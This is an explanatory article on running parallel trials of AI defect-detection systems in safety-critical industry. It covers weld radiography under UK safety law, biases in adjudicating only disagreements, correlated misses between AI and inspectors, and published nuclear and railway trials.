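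Shutting down a running plant to examine the weld might cost £500,000, and both regulators count lost production as part of the sacrifice. ONR's guide includes a suggestion from John Locke, a former head of HSE, for how far the sacrifice may exceed the benefit before the disproportion is gross. He proposed a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and from about two to around ten for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. Before anyone confirms the crack, the expected harm is £1,200, and even ten times that is far below the cost of a shutdown. Once someone has confirmed it, the expected harm is £200,000, and a factor of three is enough to justify shutting down. These figures are invented, and ONR accepts such sums only in support of a reasoned argument, but they show why a cheap check should come first. HSE also expects dutyholders to use planned maintenance to keep shutdown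 costs down, and weld 212 is cheapest to examine before Friday.

So if the check costs little and the model does better than chance, the argument establishes a duty to check the weld, but not to reject it. ONR's guide warns that safety measures can bring new risks, for example through spurious activation. Similarly, a welder who grinds out a sound joint may replace it with a worse one.

### Knowledge gained in a trial

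HSE holds that health and safety law applies regardless of the technology, including AI, so a company would find it hard to justify disregarding a warning because it came from a trial.

Nuclear sites have a more specific duty under Licence Condition 28, which ONR attaches to site licences. It applies when an examination, inspection, maintenance or test reveals "any matter indicating that the safe operation or safe condition" of the plant may be affected. The person supervising the work must tell the licensee "forthwith", and the licensee must take appropriate action and have the matter recorded and investigated.

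It is debatable whether a model's reading of a film falls under this condition. Radiography is an examination, and "may be affected" is a low threshold. But the condition is about regular examination of plant that affects safety, and this examination tests the model as much as the weld. A new joint on an unfinished pipe may not be covered. Most of the doubt disappears once a qualified person looks at the film and agrees that the line could be a crack.

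In its 2026 sandbox report, which is not a formal regulatory position, ONR supports learning from trials if robust controls ensure that the systems can "fail safely". In a parallel deployment, the danger is that nobody reads a correct output.

Sealing the log so that no manager knows about the crack is a weak defence, because the dutyholder can foresee that some of the sealed warnings will be true. It is running the trial partly because the model might find things that inspectors miss. ONR reduces the ALARP test to asking what more the dutyholder could do and why it shouldn't do it. The dutyholder could obviously read a short list of severe reports, and complicating the trial's statistics is a poor reason not to.

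### The argument for leaving the report alone

The people running the trial still have good reasons to keep the log closed. If the model's reports regularly send accepted welds back for reinspection, the model has some authority, and inspectors will notice which welds return. That partly undoes the blinding and spoils the comparison.

Too many reports can also make the plant less safe. Adelard points out that even an AI with no safety role can increase risk if its frequent false alarms stress operators. Suppose the plant's inspectors re-examine all 506 reported welds and find three of the six cracks. If the extra work lowers their detection rate on ordinary films from 90% to 87%, they miss three more cracks, which cancels the gain. About 5% more films probably wouldn't lower the rate that much, but a model that flagged 30% of sound welds would add 3,000 films, which easily could.

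Under HSE's guidance, if a precaution moves risk from one group of people to another but the hazard is the same, the employer must subtract the added risk from the benefit. The same reasoning should apply when risk moves from one weld to another. *Ways of Working* also records industry feedback that excessive caution about one risk can increase another.

A crack in weld 212 would endanger the people working near the pipe whether or not the plant had tried AI, and this plant can check for one for £50. The duty to act on the AI's report can still seem unfair, because a plant that never tried AI would have put the weld into service in good faith. A badly designed rule could put managers off running trials.

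These objections are strong against checking every report and against telling the inspectors what the model found, but much weaker against making a few discreet checks of the most serious reports.

### Three rules for urgent reports

A plant can keep all the AI's reports secret until the run ends, have an independent person review the severe ones, or show all of them to the inspectors as advice. Suppose a plant chooses independent review, and a higher score threshold reduces the model's reports to 24, of which four are correct.

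| | Silence until the run ends | Independent review of severe reports | Open advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the reports during the run | Nobody | The data custodian and a reviewer | Inspectors and their supervisor |
| Does the incumbent method keep its authority? | Yes | Yes, over accepting or rejecting a weld, but the AI can prompt another inspection | Only formally |
| What happens to the data | All inspectors' decisions stay independent | First decisions stay independent, and a few welds leave the parallel run | The inspectors' unaided decisions are lost |
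| Missed cracks found before service, out of ten | None | About two | Unknown |

Withholding the AI's reports until the run ends gives the cleanest comparison. This is defensible when a missed defect could do little harm, as on a handrail, or when no weld enters service before the run ends. On a construction site, for example, pipes may stay empty for months, which leaves time to open the log and act on it. In an operating plant, withholding the reports is hard to reconcile with ALARP. It can also make them much harder to check, because weld 212 may be hot and under insulation by the end of the run.

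Showing inspectors the model's alarms might help them find the most cracks if the model is good, but it ends the parallel deployment, even though the inspectors still sign the decisions. They would also see hundreds of false alarms from a model whose value they can't judge.

For welds whose failure could injure someone, independent review is the best of the three options, but it needs the most preparation. Before the run, the plant sets the score and the types of defect that count as severe. The comparison of outputs can wait for a monthly batch, but urgent reports can't, so the custodian has to receive the inspectors' final decisions every day. When the model reports a severe defect in a weld that an inspector accepted, the custodian gives the film to the reviewer, a qualified radiographer from outside the inspection department and the AI project. The custodian does this by hand so that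 the link between the plant and the AI stays one-way.

The reviewer examines the film without the model's mark, writes down an opinion, and then looks at the mark. If a crack seems possible, the reviewer puts the weld on hold and orders a fresh inspection by the accepted method, but can't reject the weld. A different inspector makes the new decision without knowing why the film has come back. To hide the reason, the custodian can mix the film with, say, four that the model did not flag. Even if the reviewer sent on all 24 severe reports, this would add only 120 readings.

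The fresh inspection should include a new exposure where the procedure allows one. A crack that one inspector missed is probably harder to see than most, so a second inspector with the same film may well miss it too. If the reviewer still sees a crack and the second inspector doesn't, the weld should stay on hold under the plant's normal procedure for doubtful joints. The disagreement between two qualified people is then a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the model's output.

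If the AI's report leads to no action, the reviewer also has to record why. In their 2023 pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency recommended "a spirit of distrust" towards AI at first, but added that an operator may ultimately have to justify overruling it. For weld 212, a note such as "scratch on the film, absent from the second exposure" would be enough.

This rule gives the AI a little authority, but only over the 24 severe reports. These are about 0.2% of all the welds, and the plant can list them separately. It can still compare the two original outputs on every weld. It should not treat the reviewer's findings as a fair score, because the reviewer looks only for cracks that the model caught and the inspectors missed, never for cracks that the model missed.

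Independent review only works if there is time for it. An AI that shadows a pressure controller may report a danger seconds before it happens, too late for a reviewer to respond. The plant then has to depend on its existing alarms and automatic shutdown, as it did before the trial, and the reviewer reads the report afterwards.

The plant also needs to decide in advance which results would end the run. With the figures above, reviews should confirm about two missed cracks in 10,100 welds. If they confirm ten in the first thousand, the inspectors are missing far more than the plant assumed. British employers must review a risk assessment when they have reason to suspect it is no longer valid, and this result would give them one. The plant would have to open the rest of the log, re-examine the welds it had already accepted, and give up the blinded comparison if necessary.

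## What a difference between the two outputs shows

When the inspector accepts weld 212 and the model rejects it, the log shows that they disagree but not why. The plant then has to find out which output was right using evidence independent of both methods, a step called adjudication. The best available evidence about a case is called its reference standard. For a weld, that usually means cutting the joint open, which gives a dependable answer but destroys the weld, so a plant can't do it often.

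### Five explanations for weld 212

The model may be wrong. The line it marked could be the shadow of an uneven weld edge, which a model might mistake for a crack if its training data included few of them. Or the inspector may be wrong, and the line is a crack.

The two methods may also have worked from different images. If dust on the scanner's glass left a line on the AI system's copy, that line won't be on the inspector's film, and the outputs can differ even though each output fits the image it was based on. A scan filed under the wrong weld number has the same effect. The plant should leave such cases out of any judgement about the inspector but still count them against the AI system, because it will be using the same scanner and file names if it ever relies on the model.

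Both methods may have detected the line but applied different rules to it. For example, the welding code might tolerate a shallow groove of that length, while the people who labelled the training films marked every groove as a defect. The inspector would then accept the weld and the model would reject it, although neither had misread the film. Thresholds also cause differences, since a cautious setting produces more false alarms and fewer missed defects. ONR calls this balance the operating point and wants dutyholders to consider it when they specify the system. ONR's weld scheme finds and classifies defects in separate steps, so reviewers could tell from a log of both steps whether the model found something extra or judged the same line more strictly.

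Sometimes nobody ever finds out which output was right. Weld 212 may already be carrying steam, or an ultrasonic scan may be inconclusive. Medical laboratories, which routinely compare new tests with accepted ones, have the same problem. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports an investigation of 62 discrepancies between a new test for brain infections and the comparison tests. The researchers could not resolve 34 of them, in five cases because too little of the sample was left.

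It makes sense to do the quick checks first. The custodian can confirm the weld number and compare the scan with the film in minutes, then look up whether the two results differed on the line or on the rule. Only the remaining cases need a new exposure, an ultrasonic scan or a cut through the weld.

### From "they differ" to "the inspection is deficient"

A supplier with a long list of discrepancies will be tempted to conclude that the plant's inspection practice is deficient. That conclusion needs at least four premises:

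1. Both methods judged the same case.
2. The adjudication was independent of both methods.
3. The incumbent method was wrong.
4. The error recurs.

"The same case" means the same weld, judged by the same acceptance rule at the same time. Some cracks form days after welding, and others grow in service. If an ultrasonic scan finds a crack in weld 212 six months after the inspector accepted it, the inspector may still have been right.

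A more senior inspector, the obvious choice to adjudicate a discrepancy, is not fully independent, having had much the same training and looking at the same film. FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that repeating either of the two tests to settle discrepancies gives no useful information about performance. A majority vote that includes the AI is no better. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third test on the discrepant samples, and took the majority result as the standard for judging the original two. Each test's result therefore helped set the standard it was judged against, and whenever the two agreed, they were correct by definition. FDA objects to standards of this kind because they tend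 to exaggerate how well the new test agrees with them.

Whether the accepted method was wrong depends on whether the term covers only the inspector's reading of the film or the whole procedure, including the choice of exposure. If a crack lies at an angle that leaves no trace on the film, an inspector who reports no crack has read the film correctly, but the procedure has still missed the crack. Blaming the inspector would lead the plant to retrain someone who made no mistake.

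One missed crack is little evidence of how often inspectors would miss similar ones. The plant can learn more by adding the film, unmarked, to the work of five other inspectors after the run ends. If one of them misses the crack, the original miss was probably a lapse, and a second reading would catch most cases like it. If four miss it, a second reading would be nearly useless, and that kind of joint needs a different technique.

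Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because "deficient" implies a standard. Inspectors who find 180 of 200 defects have a detection rate of 90%, the figure in ONR's target (leaving aside its confidence level). Their 20 misses could all be of recurring kinds and the practice would still meet that figure. But an overall rate can hide a low rate for one kind of defect. If 30 of the 200 defects are failures of fusion in thick-walled pipe, and the inspectors miss nine of those, they find only 70% of that kind. A pattern like this would be much better grounds for calling the practice deficient than a long list of unrelated misses.

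The opposite inference, that the AI is good enough because the two outputs agree, has a similar gap. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often evaluate AI against human or automated systems that were never formally certified. The developers are then arguing only that the AI is no worse than the baseline, which justifies no more confidence in the AI than in the baseline.

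### An example with 10,000 films

In a hypothetical parallel run of 10,000 films, 200 of the welds have defects serious enough for rejection. Somebody eventually learns the true condition of every weld, though no real plant could afford to find this out.

| | Defective welds | Sound welds | All films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both reject | 158 | 40 | 198 |
| Only the inspectors reject | 22 | 60 | 82 |
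| Only the AI rejects | 12 | 260 | 272 |
| Both accept | 8 | 9,440 | 9,448 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The inspectors find 158 + 22 = 180 defects, or 90%, and the AI finds 158 + 12 = 170, or 85%. But during the run the plant has only the figures in the right-hand column, which contains 82 + 272 = 354 discrepancies.

The two methods agree on 9,646 films, or 96.5%. A model that accepted every film would be useless, yet it would agree with the inspectors on the 9,720 films they accepted, or 97.2%. Because nearly all welds are sound, overall agreement mostly measures how often both methods get the easy cases right.

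The FDA therefore discourages reporting overall agreement alone and asks for separate figures for positive and negative results. Of the 280 films that the inspectors rejected, the AI rejected 198, or 71%. This figure is more informative than overall agreement, but it still changes with the quality of the welding. If better welders halved the number of defects, it would fall to about 63%, even though neither the inspectors nor the AI had become less accurate.

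None of these figures measures accuracy. The eight defects that both missed are in the 9,448 films that both accepted, and nothing in the log shows which films contain them.

### Adjudicating only the disagreements

With 354 discrepancies and 9,646 agreements, a plant will naturally want to investigate the discrepancies and assume the agreements are correct. On that assumption, all 198 films that both methods rejected count as defects. Adjudication adds 22 that only the inspectors found and 12 that only the AI found, for a total of 232. The inspectors then appear to have found 220 of the 232 (94.8%) and the AI 210 (90.5%).

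Both figures are about five points too high because the 40 shared false alarms count as successful detections and the eight shared misses no longer count as misses, so the AI appears to meet a 90% target that it fails.

A weld plant can correct part of this error with little extra work, because welders already grind out rejected joints and someone can record what they find. Removing the 40 false alarms leaves 192 known defects, of which the inspectors found 93.8% and the AI 88.5%. The rest of the error comes from the eight welds that nobody had any reason to open.

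Relying only on the welds that the welders open would be worse. They open the 280 that the inspectors rejected, which contain 180 defects. The inspectors necessarily found all 180, because the welders open only what the inspectors rejected, while the AI found 158, or 88%. All 12 defects that only the AI found would not be counted. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem in medicine, where leaving out patients whose true condition nobody checked biases the accuracy estimates if the choice of whom to check was selective.

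For decades, medical statisticians have criticised the practice of adjudicating only disagreements, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) argued that it would be sounder to also check some cases on which the tests agree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is.

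FDA gives an example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease. The new test detects 44 of the 51, or 86.3%. If investigators use a reference standard only on the nine patients for whom the new and old tests disagree, and correct the old test's results accordingly, the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8%, when compared with the corrected results. This calculation leaves out six patients whose disease both tests missed and counts one healthy patient who tested positive on both as a correct detection.

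FDA adds that this procedure can't lower apparent agreement, even if a coin toss settles the discrepancies. With the weld figures, a coin toss would raise agreement more than the correct answers would. The AI was right in 72 of the 354 discrepancies, so correcting the inspectors' outputs in those cases would raise overall agreement from 96.5% to 97.2%. Tossing a coin would settle about 177 discrepancies in the AI's favor and raise agreement to 98.2%.

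Defenders of discrepant analysis have claimed that it causes little bias in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a test correctly clears. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes this, but the bias is small in the weld example, where the AI appears to accept 97.3% of sound welds and really accepts 96.9%. Discrepant analysis also gets closer to the AI's true detection rate of 85% than treating the inspectors as infallible, which would give 71%. But it overstates the AI's performance, which is more dangerous than understating it when deciding whether to trust a model with pressure pipework.

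An easy way to avoid this bias is to investigate discrepancies without changing the scores. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of extra tests on discrepant samples but does not use them to recalculate performance. The meningitis evaluation, by contrast, reports that positive agreement "improved" to 95.3% after resolution, although more than half of the discrepancies were still unresolved.

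### Which method finds more defects

Adjudicated discrepancies can show which method does better. The comparison depends on the 22 defects that only the inspectors found and the 12 that only the AI found. The 158 defects that both found and the eight that both missed favour neither method.

McNemar's test asks how surprising such a split would be if both methods were equally good at finding defects. Each of the 34 would then be like a coin toss. The statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

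(22 − 12)² / (22 + 12) = 100 / 34 ≈ 2.9

The statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion, since 34 fair coin tosses produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. The inspectors found ten more defects than the AI in this batch, but the batch is too small to show that they would find more again. For false alarms, the same formula gives (260 − 60)² / 320 = 125, so there is no real doubt that the AI raises more.

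The plant has to adjudicate the discrepancies before it runs McNemar's test on defects. Comparing the raw discrepancies, 272 against 82, would give a highly significant result, but it would show only that the AI rejects more welds. That can be worth knowing. *High-volume workflow and performance comparisons for Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae testing* applied McNemar's test to the paired results of two laboratory tests, which can show whether one returns more positives but not which is more accurate.

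Unsettled cases can change the result of the comparison. Suppose the plant can't settle 40 of the 272 films that only the AI rejected, and ten of the other 232 turn out to show defects. If none of the 40 shows a defect, the inspectors lead 22 to 10 in defects that only one side caught. If all of them do, the AI leads 50 to 22. At the rate among the settled films, about two of the 40 would show defects, but unsettled films are unlikely to be typical. For ambiguous test results, FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them all as positive and once counting them all as negative. The plant can do the same with its unsettled welds.

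FDA also notes that resolving the discrepancies shows which test is right more often but not by how much. The weld plant can learn slightly more if it examines the 198 welds that both methods rejected. It then knows that the inspectors found 180 defects and the AI 170, a ratio that stays the same however many defects both missed. To turn those counts into detection rates, the plant needs the total number of defects, including those that both methods missed.

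### Estimating the shared misses

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Engineers can borrow this method, called capture and recapture, by treating the inspectors' finds as marked fish. Of the 170 defects that the AI found, the inspectors had also found 158, or 93%. If the inspectors found the same share of all defects, the total is:

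180 × 170 / 158 ≈ 194

Capture-recapture gives an estimate of 194 defects. The plant already knows of 192, which would leave about two that both the inspectors and the AI missed, but there are really eight. The method assumes that the AI is as likely to find a defect the inspectors missed as one they found. Here, the AI found 88% of the defects that the inspectors found, but only 12 of the 20 (60%) that they missed. When misses tend to coincide like this, the method underestimates the total, so the 194 is best read as a minimum.

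More elaborate statistical models are meant to allow for such dependence. FDA is wary of them because different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting a range of results under different assumptions.

The alternative is to examine some of the welds that both methods accepted. Hawkins and colleagues proposed this approach, and FDA considers it necessary for unbiased estimates. The plant would not cut open hundreds of apparently sound joints, so it would probably use ultrasonic scans from several angles, which can also miss a few defects.

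Even with a perfect scan, a small random check would probably find none of the eight shared misses. If the plant checks the welds on 500 of the 9,448 films, each shared miss has a 94.7% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all eight are left out is about 0.947⁸, or 65%, so the chance of finding at least one is 35%. Finding exactly one would suggest about 19 shared misses in total. Finding none would be only mildly reassuring, because even if there were 55 shared misses, the check would find none of them about one time in 20. The inspectors' true detection rate would then be 73%.

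The plant is more likely to find a shared miss if it checks a larger share of the difficult films. Suppose it classes 1,000 of the jointly accepted films as difficult, because the image is poor or the model's score fell just short of rejection, and six of the eight shared misses are among them. If it checks 400 of these and 100 of the rest, the chance of finding at least one miss rises from 35% to about 95% for the same number of scans. It has to pick the welds at random within each group and weight the results by the share checked, so each miss found among the difficult films counts as two and a half. If the plant has misjudged which films are difficult, it loses much of this advantage.

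### Why both methods miss the same defects

If the AI's misses were unrelated to the inspectors' misses, the AI would miss 15% of the 20 defects the inspectors missed, or three. It misses eight, and there are several plausible reasons.

Both methods depend on the same film. A crack at an unfavourable angle to the radiation may leave no visible trace, and then neither skill nor computing power can recover it from the image. A film taken from the wrong side of the pipe or exposed too briefly also affects both methods. To find defects that the film does not show, the plant needs a different kind of measurement.

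The model may also have learned the inspectors' mistakes. ONR describes supervised learning as training a model on labelled examples so that its outputs are consistent with those labels. If the labels are past inspection decisions, every cracked weld that an inspector accepted becomes an example of a sound weld. The more closely the model copies its training labels, the fewer discrepancies the parallel run produces and the less it can reveal about the inspectors. Labels from welds that somebody cut open would avoid this, but few exist. ONR notes that defects of any kind are scarce in nuclear welding because manufacturing quality is high, and that developers may have to consider synthetic data or data from other applications.

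Difficulty alone could explain the eight shared misses, even if the model had never seen an inspector's decision. Suppose 180 of the defects are easy and 20 are hard. The inspectors miss 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, and the AI misses 10% and 60%. This gives the same totals as before, 20 misses for the inspectors and 30 for the AI. Within each group the misses are completely unrelated. The expected number of shared misses is then:

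180 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.9 + 6.6 = 7.5

Two methods can be independent in the ordinary sense, with different designs and no contact between them, and still miss the same cracks because some cracks are hard for both to detect.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voting mechanism takes the majority output. The technique works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

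Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program analysed simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

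Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson could reject independence at the 99% level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

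Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong results when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred at both universities.

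Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes people's individual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second possibility should worry anyone developing a weld inspection model. If developers keep adjusting the model until it matches the inspectors on archived films, they remove the errors that only the model makes and keep those it shares with the inspectors.

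The paper also criticises a shortcut in software testing that closely resembles discrepant analysis. Some engineers had proposed running two versions of a program on many test cases and assuming the output was correct whenever the two versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had done this, so they could easily have missed faults that both versions shared.

Most of the programmers in the experiment had less than a year of experience outside their studies, and their programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A human and a neural network are also far less alike than two students writing Pascal, so their errors may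 well overlap less. The experiment can't show how much errors overlap at a weld plant, but it is a good reason to measure the overlap before relying on it being small.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. The subject is topical again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started generating many versions from one specification, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

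### Multiplying the miss rates

A recent argument for using AI as a safety check depends on the same assumption. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) objects to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that the important measure is how many hazards the person and the AI both miss. If a researcher misses 20% and the AI misses 30%, together they miss 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, so even a mediocre AI removes most of the remaining risk.

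The general point is sound, and a parallel run can support it. The AI in the weld example is worse than the inspectors at finding defects, yet it found 12 that they missed. But the 6% figure holds only if the misses are unrelated. With miss rates of 20% and 30%, the share of hazards that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%, and at 20% the AI catches none of the hazards that the accepted method misses.

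Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and wants benchmarks to measure them, but assumes that errors are largely uncorrelated when the AI acts as an adviser or auditor, because a model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. This is reasonable for lapses of attention, since the model probably won't miss an obvious crack that an inspector overlooks at the end of a night shift. It is much less convincing for a faint crack on a poor film, which is hard to find even without fatigue.

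For the weld plant, multiplying the miss rates gives 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5%. A manager who used that figure would expect three of the 200 defective welds to get past both the inspectors and the AI, when the real number is eight.

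## What industrial trials have found

Few organisations have published comparisons on real industrial cases, and most fail to meet at least one condition for a parallel deployment. The closest match is a 2022 trial at an American nuclear plant, where an AI-assisted reading and the official inspection reached the same results. The largest counts come from American railways, but the tool there is an automated measuring system, not AI.

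### A second reading of a reactor lid

The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings, called penetrations, for the tubes operators use to control the reaction. During a shutdown, technicians pass an ultrasonic probe over the inside of each one and record the echoes. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an inspection produces about four miles of data, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch needs a closer look. Qualified analysts normally read all of it in shifts around the clock.

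In early 2022, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran a second analysis at a plant whose owner had volunteered. Its model marked suspicious regions, and EPRI's analysts reviewed only those regions to decide whether a tube was cracked. The trial therefore tested the model and analysts working together.

Both teams read the same fresh data from 78 penetrations. The plant's usual contractor followed the qualified procedure. The teams had no contact except through the utility's lead inspection staff, who passed on the data and reviewed both sets of results. Those staff were also responsible for the official inspection, so the AI's results could have led to action. EPRI reports that its analysis did not interfere with the official one.

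The model flagged about 2% of the data, or 141 metres out of 7 kilometres. EPRI's analysts reached the same results as the contractor, and every relevant indication (a signal that an inspector has to assess) was in the flagged 2%. About 56% of the flags came from the edge of the weld or from mechanical marks, which an inspector should look at anyway. About 13% of the flags had no identifiable cause in the tube.

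This is a good result, but it is hard to say how good. EPRI describes no independent check on the two readings, so nobody would know about a crack that both teams missed. EPRI also doesn't report how many relevant indications there were, and finding two out of two would be much weaker evidence than finding 50 out of 50.

Before the live comparison, the team tried the model on data from the plant's previous inspection. It flagged 5% of that data, partly because it repeatedly flagged a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained it on site with three files from that inspection, checked it against benchmark data, and used the new version for the live cases. This did not invalidate the comparison, because the count had not started. But a model that learns to ignore a harmless pattern may also ignore a crack in the same place, and the benchmark check would reveal this only if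 the benchmark data included such cracks.

The time savings are large. The trial reading took about four minutes per penetration, or just over five hours for all 78. EPRI Journal cites a laboratory estimate of about 90 minutes per penetration without AI, which would total 117 hours. EPRI (2025) reports that AI cut the review from four days to about four hours in one field trial. Nearly all of this saving comes from not reading the unflagged data, so it is worth having only if the model misses nothing important in that data.

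The trial did not change the official inspection. EPRI now advises utilities that they can use the tool, without formal qualification, as a backup check on an inspection. A utility that reopens a reading because of that check is then using the AI as a second reader.

EPRI also replayed old data from an American plant where several inspections in a row had missed or misjudged flaws on the inside of the tubes. The model marked 13% of the data, including every flawed region in every one of those inspections. Marking 13% at random would have caught each region only about one time in eight. The AI might well have helped the inspectors years earlier, although a flag might have made no difference where an inspector had seen a flaw and misjudged it. The flaws were already known when EPRI ran the test, so the AI did not reveal that the inspections were failing.

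### From double-checking to reliance at Ringhals

In 2025 the Swedish utility Vattenfall used AI in the official inspection of reactor lids at two units of its Ringhals plant. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing reports that the system came from EPRI and the Finnish company Trueflaw, and that Wesdyne was the inspection contractor. EPRI Journal describes the system as the first AI application at a nuclear power plant to need regulatory approval.

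Vattenfall wanted the AI to screen all the data before any analyst saw it. The system first had to pass a blind test on metal specimens with known flaws, and it found every flaw. The human examiners then took their part of the test with access to both the areas the AI had flagged and the full data, and all of them passed. EPRI Journal gives no results for examiners working without the AI, so the test doesn't show how much the AI helped them.

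At the first inspection, the analysts did not trust the model and re-read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident it was missing nothing, and at the next inspection they relied on it from the start.

The AI was part of the official method, so this was not a parallel deployment. The double-checking could still have produced a useful comparison, but EPRI Journal gives no counts from it, and the analysts probably knew what the AI had flagged. Several days is also a very short time to learn whether a model misses cracks. Almost all the data from a reactor lid is clean, and on clean data a model that can't find cracks looks as good as one that can. The blind test is much better evidence for the Ringhals system than the analysts' growing confidence.

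### Welds with known flaws

Where real defects are rare, a laboratory can make its own to test a model. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) describes tests done for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on another Trueflaw model, which reads ultrasonic scans of welds between two different metals. The researchers scanned mock-up welds containing deliberately made cracks and notches, and a senior inspector compared each of the model's calls with the known flaws.

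The April 2025 version found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40. With so few flaws, the 95% bounds on the detection rate run from about 81% to 99%. Only 44% of its calls were on real flaws, so about 47 were false. Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reports that a newer version found every flaw but raised more false alarms. Some of the improvement in detection may just come from a more cautious threshold.

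No analyst read the same scans without the model, so it is unknown whether 37 out of 40 is better or worse than the accepted method. The mock-ups provide a dependable reference standard, which the 2022 field trial lacked, but they can't show how well the model would perform on a working plant's own welds and mistakes.

The same researchers also trained their own neural networks, including one that they trained on a flat steel plate with saw cuts and then tested on a pipe section with fatigue cracks. Of the 480 test images, 128 showed flaws, and the network found none of them. Its accuracy was still 73% because it correctly passed the 352 images without flaws.

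### Track inspection on American railways

US federal rules require railways to inspect many main lines by eye twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle that runs on the rails. Railways also use automated systems that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their relative height. The systems in the trials take these measurements with optical and inertial sensors mounted on a train. The regulator doesn't describe them as AI, and they mainly compare measurements with fixed limits. But as with the weld model, the question is whether automation can take over part of an accepted human inspection.

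The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) covers trials by six large railways. BNSF went first. Its plan (Federal Railroad Administration, 2018) kept visual inspections at their normal frequency for the first 60 days and added roughly weekly geometry runs. Later phases cut the visual inspections.

Even in those 60 days, people acted on the automated output. Staff at a data centre checked each reported defect and passed it to field crews, who had to deal with it within 24 hours. The equivalent at the weld plant would be grinding out every joint the model rejected, in some cases before the inspector had seen the film and had a chance to find the defect.

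The evidence about actual track defects was fairly good. The regulator's inspectors visited reported locations to confirm the measurements, and the regulator ran its own measuring cars over the network and compared their data with the railways' findings. This second check was only partly independent, because the regulator's cars measure the same geometry and use the same calibration procedures as the railways do.

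BNSF's own counts are striking. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track* quotes the company as having found 4,796 geometry defects by manual inspection over 39.2 million miles. In the same period, its geometry cars found 64,657 while covering 97% fewer miles. These figures support very different headlines:

| Way of comparing | Automated finds for each visual find |
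| --- | --- |
| Total defects found | About 13 |
| Defects per mile inspected | About 450 |

The Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade association, gave a different figure, saying that automated systems in BNSF's pilot found 200 defects for every one found by eye, according to *Trains*.

Comparing defects found per mile inspected is unfair to human inspectors if they check the same track more often. Suppose two identical miles of track each develop one defect a year. A perfect inspector who checks one of them 100 times a year finds one defect in 100 miles of inspection, while a perfect measuring car that checks the other once a month finds one in 12. The car's rate is about eight times as high, even though both found every defect. The same problem affects BNSF's figures in The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, which are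 0.01 defects per 100 miles for manual inspection and 4.54 for the test section.

The ratio of about 13 to one is harder to dismiss. Inspectors visit busy track far more often than the cars do, so they had probably passed many of the 64,657 defects several times before a car found them. Small defects are also physically harder for inspectors to detect. The automated systems can detect a deviation of 0.04 inches in the distance between the rails. According to the regulator, a person on foot with good hand tools will more likely measure to within an eighth of an inch, and an inspector in a moving vehicle can easily see only the larger deviations.

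These trials showed that the accepted method, visual inspection, misses many geometry defects when used alone, but they don't show that it is poor overall. Inspectors also look at the roadbed and the track structure, and track inspectors told the regulator that their experience matters especially at switches. A Federal Railroad Administration research report found no overall difference between visual and automated inspection in the ability to detect deteriorated or anomalous track. It used signal detection theory, which, unlike a simple count of defects, measures the ability to tell bad track from good separately from the readiness to report a defect.

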